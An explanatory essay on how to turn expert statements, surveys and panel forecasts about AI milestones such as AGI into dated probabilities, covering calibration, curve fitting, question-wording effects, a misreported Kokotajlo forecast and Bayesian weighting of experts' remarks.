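# Using expert opinion to estimate AI milestones, and deciding whose judgement to weight

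## Milestones, estimates and the experts behind them

Nobody can measure in advance when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, so people who need a date rely on expert opinion. They collect remarks from interviews, survey answers and forecasts from standing panels, and try to turn these into probabilities. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists on the question since at least 2009. The answers now range from next year to the end of the century, partly because the experts disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

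A milestone is a stated level of AI capability or effect whose arrival someone can date. It can be as narrow as a score on a benchmark or as broad as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People often talk about "timelines" without saying which milestone they mean. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists several events that people may mean by the word. These could happen years apart, and include the development of a system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

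### The forms an estimate takes

A milestone estimate is a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates, that a milestone will have arrived. The simplest form is a probability by a date, such as "10% by 2027". A fuller form is a median date with a range around it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. An invented forecaster might spread her belief like this:

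| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

The running total reaches 50% at the end of 2031, which is her median. The middle half of her probability runs from early 2029 to the end of 2040. Her most likely year, the mode, is 2028, three years before the median, because the long tail of late dates makes the median later. The difference between mode and median has caused confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

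Adding a condition to the question also changes the median. If we ask the same forecaster for her median assuming the milestone arrives by 2040, she drops the last row, and the halfway point of the remaining 75% of probability falls in early 2030. That is almost two years earlier than her original median, though her views haven't changed.

The same thing happens in a prominent current forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned repeatedly since 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. That implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%). Extending the calculation using the panel's range puts the unconditional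 chance at 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since group medians do not multiply exactly, but quoting "2050" without the condition gives a date several years too early.

The remaining form is a "percent of the way" figure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If a researcher has worked for 12 years and answers 40%, a steady pace implies another 18 years (12 × 60 ÷ 40). The median projection was 19 years. The percentage describes distance covered, so 80% does not mean an 80% chance. Converting it to a date requires an assumption about speed, and a steady pace is doubtful here because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, while only 17% said the first half.

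Respondents to a survey like this one typically give three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst gets a group result by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement, so a survey's headline date depends on the analyst as well as the respondents.

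### Calibration and the Brier score

People usually judge forecasters by their calibration and their Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

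Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to one event, which happens, and 20% to another, which does not. The squared gaps between her forecasts and the outcomes are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and her Brier score is their average, 0.065. Someone who answered 50% both times would score 0.25. Someone who gave 95% to both events would score about 0.45, nearly all of it from the event that did not happen.

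Two forecasts provide almost no evidence of calibration, which takes dozens of settled questions to measure. Calibration is also not enough by itself. A person who gives every event the long-run average rate can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling likely events from unlikely ones, which the Brier score penalises. For broad AI milestones, the more basic problem is a lack of resolved forecasts, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted this review from the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed and checked it. Nobody has a Brier score for dating AGI, so any record an expert has comes from easier or nearer questions.

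### Who the experts are

Published AI researchers are the largest group of experts whose estimates are on record. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. The October 2023 round, reported by Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents. The latest round ran in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting AI progress.

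Leaders and staff at AI laboratories see new systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that selection effects and incentives bias company leaders towards early dates. It still gives their estimates some weight because they have the best view of the next generation of models.

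Organisers picked superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events, and many have no special knowledge of AI. It is unclear whether skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to a technology without precedent.

Economists and policy researchers contribute to the debate largely through LEAP, whose "experts" also include AI scientists and people from industry. LEAP's experts are therefore a different population from those in the AI Impacts surveys. An economist may well know less than a machine-learning researcher about what a model can do but more about how fast firms will adopt it, and which kind of knowledge matters depends on the milestone.

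A much smaller group specialises in AI timelines and builds explicit models of them. The best known is the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. Its main milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

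The groups of experts overlap, so counting someone in two of them counts one opinion twice. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is also a leader of Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an outstanding record. Paul Christiano, whose warnings about AI risk drew wide attention in November 2026, sits on OpenAI's board.

Experts give their views in several ways. In a public remark, made in an interview, talk, essay or post, the speaker chooses the wording, the milestone and often whether to give a number. An elicited forecast answers a question that someone else has defined. A survey collects such answers once from many people. A panel questions the same people again, so researchers can tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. For instance, 264 LEAP participants answered both the first and the eighth waves. In a tournament,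 competitors forecast a common set of questions, as superforecasters and AI experts did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Metaculus, an open forecasting site, pools answers from anyone who chooses to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's AGI question attracts people unusually interested in AI.

### Current estimates and their definitions

The newest forecasts follow a November 5, 2026 report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR's researchers concluded that AI development there was running roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check how convincing it is.

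Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", a broader milestone than the automated coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for it moved from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

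| Who, and when | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; most LEAP panelists must agree that it exists | Median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if it arrives before 2100 |
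| LEAP superforecasters, same wave | Same | Median 2047, same condition |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| Same survey | Every occupation open to automation | Median 2098 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 (80,000 Hours) | AGI: a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
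| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Same authors | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as of April 2025 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | AGI, no common definition | Within five years |
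| Some forecasters, including laboratory leaders, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | AGI, definitions vary | Within one to four years |

Differing definitions explain much of this spread. In the AI Impacts survey alone, the forecasts for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation are 56 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it, though question wording probably plays a part. Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on a Cybernews poll of October 2026, puts their share at 22.3%, where AGI means a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll had only 103 respondents, too few for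 it to carry much weight.

But some differences are the opposite of what the definitions would predict. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and allows up to five times the human cost. The AI researchers' median date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI, even though HLMI is harder and should come later. LEAP also requires a commercial product and agreement among panelists, which adds some delay, but probably not enough to reverse the order.

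The gap with the AI Futures Project is larger. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that systems better than top experts will automate all white-collar work before 2028. LEAP's median expert considers a milestone that is, if anything, less demanding, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% without that condition. New information explains part of the gap, since the panel answered six months before the METR report. But Lifland's revision suggests that the report would shift the forecast of someone who found it persuasive by only about three years, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

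The remaining disagreement is about how to read the evidence. The LEAP groups gave similar forecasts for the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the general public 3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people can agree on such near-term, concrete questions and still disagree about AGI, because some of them regard benchmarks as a poor proxy for general ability. Naam, for example, uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

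Experts disagree even when they are forecasting the same milestone. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term precisely and put the chance at around 6%. After the METR report, thezvi still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below one half, while Lifland and colleagues called it likely. Sarma and colleagues conclude more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different views.

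The estimate therefore depends heavily on whose judgement the reader trusts. A reader who gives the AI Futures authors half the weight must assign a probability of at least 17 to 33% to the automation of white-collar work before 2028, even if everyone else gives it no chance. If those authors get a tenth of the weight, the minimum drops to between 3.5 and 6.5%.

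## Turning an expert's statement into a dated probability

Before deciding how much weight an expert deserves, a reader has to know what the expert forecast. This can be hard to establish. People rarely attach a milestone, a date and a probability to a public remark, and reporters change remarks as they pass them on. Converting a statement into a milestone estimate takes five steps:

1. Find the original wording and its date.
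2. Fix the milestone, using the speaker's own definition.
3. Work out whether the speaker called the milestone possible or gave a probability for it.
4. Note any conditions.
5. Write down the probability and the date it applies to, or record that the statement contains none.

The "none" option in the last step is important because an analyst who finds no probability and supplies a plausible one has recorded their own forecast under the expert's name.

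### Tracing a forecast to its source

On October 12, 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI in January from 2027 to 2034. In the body of the article, however, Voss attaches 2034 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, not the seven years Voss reported. This is easy to check because his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, has published the history of his forecasts. His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his January 2026 median as December 2030. Voss counted from 2027, which was only Kokotajlo's most likely year, to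 2034, which does not appear anywhere in that history as his forecast.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |

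The 2034 figure goes back to January, when the Guardian and several other newspapers covered the project's new forecasting model. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article that credits the Guardian, puts superintelligence at around 2034. The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie gave the same year for superintelligence, as did Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, which cites "multiple outlets" for Kokotajlo's change of view. Voss explains the delay in words close to Capacity's, and may have worked from that article or from a common source. Voss's headline attached 2034 to AGI, which none of the three earlier articles did.

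The AI Futures Project had already complained about the January coverage, in which reporters compared Kokotajlo's old mode with a different kind of figure, the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ a good deal from the median of the model's full set of simulations. The model's website also showed results from Eli Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters took them for Kokotajlo's view. This is probably where the 2034 date came from.

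Kokotajlo's own estimate was available at the time. The tportal article quotes his November 2025 post, in which he wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his timelines were now a bit longer. The quotation stops just before the words "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the authors said they had written to each publication. Only one publication replied, and it denied any error.

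Even an accurate January figure would have been out of date by October. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and in August Lifland and colleagues moved it earlier again. Voss told readers that Kokotajlo's dates were moving later when they had been moving earlier for six months. Anyone using a forecast should therefore look for the forecaster's latest statement as well as the original.

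### Milestones, conditions and dates

Careful people also substitute one milestone for another. In the project's history of AGI forecasts, Lifland includes a 2020 remark in which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, and a 2023 estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Neither milestone matches the project's current definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland works with Kokotajlo and can judge whether the substitution is fair, but an outsider is less able to judge and should keep the original milestone in the record.

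Conditions are easy to lose because forecasters sometimes don't state them. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues admitted that their documentation implied the dates did, while some of them had been assuming the opposite. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

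To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the reader needs to estimate how likely the condition is to hold and how likely the milestone is if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date, assuming nobody slows AI down. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the chance of the milestone to 10%. The reader's own probability is then 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). Quoting the 60% without its condition would overstate the reader's probability by a third.

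Dates can also be ambiguous. "By 2027" can mean by the start or the end of the year, and a bare "2030" could be any month. Lifland treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so a median of "2030" becomes 2030.5. Any stated convention will do for a date decades away, but the choice can change the forecast a lot for a milestone that someone expects within two years.

### Possibility and probability

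In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". The word "could" makes this a claim about possibility, and "as early as" marks 2026 as the near end of a range. The sentence gives no median, and someone could have written it whether they gave 2026 a 5% chance or a 40% chance. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, Amodei's statement will not have been wrong. A headline reading "Amodei predicts AGI by 2026" would have been, and it would also have replaced his milestone, powerful AI, with AGI.

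The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review of the field, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The year could be a median, a most likely year or an earliest plausible date. Without a defined milestone or a probability, the phrase can't be converted into a dated probability. Readers could fill both gaps with reasonable guesses, but different guesses would produce different forecasts.

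The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026) that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. These figures can go into a calculation almost unchanged, but "by 2027" is ambiguous. If Clark meant the end of 2027, his figures imply a 43% chance that it happens during 2028 if it hasn't happened before then (30 ÷ 70). If he meant the start of 2027, the 43% covers two years, or about 24% a year, and he also gave a 30% chance of it happening in the eight months after he spoke. It seems more likely that he meant the end of the year.

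Clark's implied median is less sensitive to the ambiguity. Spreading the probability evenly between his two points gives a median around the end of August 2028 on the later reading and the end of April 2028 on the earlier one. It is unclear whether "no human involvement" in his milestone rules out people who approve the budget or label data, so an analyst should check Clark's text before using the numbers.

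| Statement | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026, as an early bound | Above zero, no number |
| State of AI Report 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None |
| Clark, May 2026 (The Decoder) | AI successor built without people | End of 2027 (probably) and end of 2028 | 30% and 60% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder, with development as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 | 50% |

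In many statements, which fall between Amodei's and Clark's, the speaker gives a probability in words. In November thezvi wrote that there was "a substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027. We know roughly what he meant because he added that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year was below 50%, "but not so far under". He also called it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity could lose control of the future during 2027, but gave no number. One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 25%, and they couldn't tell from the wording who was closer.

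Sometimes a word gives at least a bound. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, which a reader can record as a probability above 50%. Recording 70% would add information that the word doesn't contain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's January post suggested that forecasters adopt "words of estimative probability", a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase has an agreed meaning. This would help if speakers used it, but a reader can't apply it to the words of someone who didn't. It is simpler to pair the word with a number, as Adamczewski does in his suggested summary of the AI Impacts survey, where "unlikely" comes with 20% and "probably" with 80%.

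A percentage in the same sentence as a word like "unlikely" may be a share of respondents rather than a probability. Voss cites a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, as evidence that predicted dates are receding. In that survey, 76% of 475 researchers considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about a method and had no date, so a respondent could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2030 from some other approach.

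### Drawing a curve through the stated points

Even a clear forecast usually covers only two or three dates. To get a probability for another year, an analyst assumes a shape for the whole forecast and fits it to the stated points. Suppose an expert in 2023 gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those dates are 4 and 24 years away, and we want the chances by 2030 and 2100.

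One common choice is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the time until a part fails. It gives the chance of arrival within *t* years as

P = 1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

where λ sets the timescale and *k* determines whether the chance per year rises or falls as time passes. Two points are enough to find both. Rearranging the formula shows that ln(−ln(1 − P)) rises in a straight line with ln *t*, and the slope of the line is *k*. The left-hand side is −2.250 at 10% and −0.367 at 50%, and ln *t* rises by 1.792 between 4 and 24 years. So *k* is 1.884 ÷ 1.792, or about 1.05, and λ comes out at about 34 years.

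Another common choice is the lognormal curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median is 24 years. On a bell curve the 10% point lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.792 ÷ 1.28, or about 1.40.

| Chance of arrival by | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (stated) | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 17% | 19% |
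| 2047 (stated) | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 91% | 80% |

The curves nearly agree on 2030, which lies between the stated points. For 2100, the lognormal gives a 20% chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived, while the Weibull gives 9%. The difference comes from the chance that a milestone that hasn't yet arrived will arrive in a given year. Under the Weibull, that chance stays at about 3% throughout the period. Under the lognormal, it falls from about 3.5% in 2027 to 1.3% in 2100, as if each year without success were a sign that the problem is hard. The expert said nothing about how this chance changes over time, so the analyst makes that assumption by choosing a curve.

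Some forecasters publish a third point, which lets us check the choice of curve. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. A lognormal curve through those points reaches 90% in about May 2030, close to his stated date of April 2030. The same method fails badly for Lifland, whose 10% and 50% dates were June 2027 and January 2030. A lognormal curve through those points reaches 90% around 2040 and a Weibull curve around 2035, but his stated date was October 2070. Presumably he thinks something could block progress for decades, which a smooth curve through his two earlier dates can't show.

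Inferring a median from a single stated probability is riskier still. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. The AI Futures Project's history converts this to a median of "something like" 2070, but assuming a constant chance each year gives 2061. In early 2020 he gave 40% by 2040, which the project converts to a median of about 2050, while a constant chance gives 2047. The project marks its conversions as guesses, and a table that lists only the medians would omit that warning.

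Adamczewski examined how much such choices affected the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma curve, which like the Weibull has two adjustable numbers and so can't generally pass through all three of a respondent's points. They also chose the fit that minimised the squared gaps in probability. By that measure, moving from 90% to almost 100% is a small error, though it turns real doubt into near-certainty. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

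He tried a different measure of fit, log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. He developed these proprietary curves himself, so he had some reason to find that they mattered. They did matter for individual respondents, but they made hardly any difference to the survey's overall result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The method of combining many people's curves into one had a much larger effect.

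A badly fitting curve distorts an estimate based on one expert more than it distorts an average of thousands. An analyst working from a single expert's remark should keep the points the expert stated. If a calculation needs a year outside those points, the analyst should try at least two curves and report the result from each.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys also show that the answer depends on the form of the question. The organisers gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Anyone with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. The median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, are far apart:

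| Milestone | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Estimates of the time until HLMI were twice as long when respondents gave a probability for a set year as when they gave a year for a set probability, rising from 5 years to 10 at the 10% level and from 20 years to 40 at the 50% level. The effect also appears for single occupations. When asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, only about 15% of respondents named a year later than 2043, but the median probability given by those asked about 2043 was 50%. The survey's published median for HLMI, 2047,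 combines both forms of the question, and using either form alone would have moved it by years.

The other large wording effect comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 the median date for the occupation question, full automation of labour, was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI, the task question. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption.

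Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about full automation came after a series of questions about particular occupations. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers one at a time may make full automation look harder. Nobody has shown that this explains the 69-year gap, and the effect would have to be very strong to do so.

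Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found that seven reported at least one of the two medians. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. He recommends merging the two questions into a single result, partly to stop people choosing the one they prefer, though he has only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. He also advises against quoting a single year. With his preferred methods, the merged forecast gives a 20% probability by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

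Adamczewski argues that a merged estimate is still useful as long as the separate results are also available. He says this in answer to a possible objection that results like these don't measure disagreement among experts, because expert opinion on the question is "undefined or unstable". His answer seems right for a survey, but it is less reassuring when there is only one interview to go on. Asking "when will we get AGI?" invites a year, and if interviewees behave like survey respondents, they will seem to expect AGI sooner than if the interviewer had asked for the chance of AGI by 2040. The record should therefore include the interviewer's question as well as the answer.

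### The LEAP scenario question

People who write a survey can also misread its answers. In one LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The general public's figure for the rapid scenario was 26%.

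The institute had asked the panelists a different question: what percentage of the panel would, when the time came, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An outside reader noticed the discrepancy after someone urged him to revise his own forecast because of the 23%.

The share of people expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that it happens. Suppose one panelist is certain that 2030 will look much like the moderate scenario, with enough striking advances that 23% of her colleagues will vote for "rapid". She answers 23%, although she gives the rapid scenario no chance at all. Another panelist also answers 23%, because he thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. We can't tell from the average answer how many panelists reasoned in each way.

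Because panelists had to choose the "closest match" from only three options, one who expects brilliant AI software engineers but no cancer cures may still pick "rapid". The chance that a scenario is the best match is therefore higher than the chance that everything in it comes true. The slow scenario is also the closest match for anyone who expects even slower progress than the institute described. The critic thought this a serious flaw, since he considered some abilities in the slow scenario close to AGI. Others disagreed, and took the modest share for "slow" as a sign that most panelists found it a reasonable minimum. He replied that the results couldn't settle whether the wording had biased them, because a defender could have found a high share reassuring too.

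The person who cited the 23% was one of the panel's forecasters. He accepted the correction, withdrew most of his claim and concluded that the question was too confusing to be useful. Other panelists may also have misread it and entered plain probabilities. If so, the average mixes answers to two different questions, and nobody can separate them.

Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the report should not have given the figures as plain probabilities, and promised to add that they referred to the "best matching" scenario. With that change, readers will no longer mistake 23% for the chance that AI does everything in the rapid scenario, but the figure is still a forecast of other people's votes rather than a probability. The safest way to record the result is to stay close to the original question and say that, on average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose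 "rapid" as the nearest match in 2030.

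## How far one opinion should move an estimate

One way to decide how much an expert's forecast should change an estimate is to treat the forecast as evidence, as one would a benchmark score. The reader starts with their own probability that the milestone is near, called the prior. They then judge how much more probable the expert's forecast would be if the milestone were near than if it were not, and update the prior using Bayes' rule. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, a technical review, calls this approach "supra Bayesian".

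### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would give this opinion if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would give it if the claim is false.

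Suppose a reader gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and then hears an expert say that it is close. If the reader thinks the expert is three times as likely to say this if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). If the expert would be almost as likely to say it either way, the ratio might be 1.1 instead of 3, and the probability would rise only to 22%.

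| Likelihood ratio | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% | 22% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 10 | 34% | 71% | 91% |

A reader who simply adopts an expert's number is also assuming a likelihood ratio. Moving from 20% to the expert's 60% raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, so the reader is treating the expert's statement as six times more likely if the milestone is near than if it is not.

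### Which remarks carry information

A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a company head tells most interviewers that AGI is close. There is a 90% chance he says this in a given interview if AGI will arrive by 2030, and an 80% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so hearing him say it moves a reader who gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance to 22%. If he instead says that AGI is a long way off, the probabilities are 10% and 20%, the ratio is 0.5, and the reader drops from 20% to 11%, a much larger change. Similarly, a well-known sceptic moves the estimate more by saying that AGI is close than by saying that it is far off. The reader needs to know which way the speaker leans, but for this calculation it doesn't matter whether the leaning comes from commercial interest, temperament or honest conviction.

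A reader usually learns more from an expert's change of mind than from a repeated view. If a researcher has said "2045" every year since 2020, a reader who follows her has already taken that into account, and hearing it again shows only that nothing in the past year changed her mind. If she now says "2035", she has probably seen something she thinks matters. The change is more informative if she has previously moved her forecast both earlier and later, as Daniel Kokotajlo has, because this suggests that her forecasts respond to events.

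How an expert's new forecast should change a reader's estimate depends on what the reader already knew. Suppose a sceptic moves their forecast from 2070 to 2050. A reader who had given weight to the 2070 forecast should move their own estimate earlier. A reader with a median of 2035 who has never heard of the sceptic learns that an informed person expects 2050, and might reasonably move later. Headlines about experts changing their minds tend to report the direction of the change, which is the useful part only for readers who had already taken the old forecast into account.

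Private knowledge can justify a much larger move. An employee who has used an unreleased model knows facts that outsiders can't look up, and a remark from that employee may be the only public sign of them. If the reader believes the employee would be six times more likely to make the remark after seeing a real advance towards the milestone than after seeing nothing special, a 20% estimate becomes 60%. This requires that the employee has seen something relevant and would have spoken differently after seeing nothing special. The second condition is hard to check from outside. An unreleased model is also much better evidence about next year than about 2045, so the same remark should move an estimate for a distant milestone less.

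### Where the ratios come from

The obvious objection is that the reader has made up the ratios. Nobody can measure how much more likely a given researcher is to sound excited if AGI is near than if it is not, because AGI has not arrived. A reader who wants an estimate of 43% can pick a ratio of 3 to get it, then present the result as a calculation.

Any likelihood ratio assigned to an expert's remark will be imprecise, but refusing to name one doesn't avoid assuming one. Anyone who hears a remark and moves from 20% to 40% has used a ratio of about 2.7, whether or not they wrote it down. Writing it down lets someone else ask whether the expert would really have been that much less likely to say this if the milestone were far off. People tend to overlook that case because it is easier to imagine why an expert who is right would speak up than why an expert who is wrong would.

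A speaker's past interviews limit how far the next one should move a reader's estimate. If a speaker has called AGI close in 18 of their last 20 interviews, a reader can expect the same in the next one with a probability of about 90%. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability that AGI is close is the old one multiplied by the chance of the remark if AGI is close, divided by the overall chance of the remark. The chance of the remark if AGI is close can't exceed 100%, so a reader who starts at 20% can't go above 22% (20 ÷ 0.9), however much they trust the speaker. For someone who says it in half of their interviews, the limit is 40%. These limits assume that past interviews are a fair guide to the next one, which fails if the speaker has a new job or the field has just changed.

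A reader can look back at several model releases and check whether an expert was more excited before the ones that turned out to be large advances. This gives a rough ratio for near-term remarks, but applying it to AGI requires a further assumption. Without such a record, the reader can run the calculation with both a low ratio and a high one. If ratios of 1.5 and 3 give estimates of 27% and 43%, and the decision is the same at both, the choice of ratio doesn't matter.

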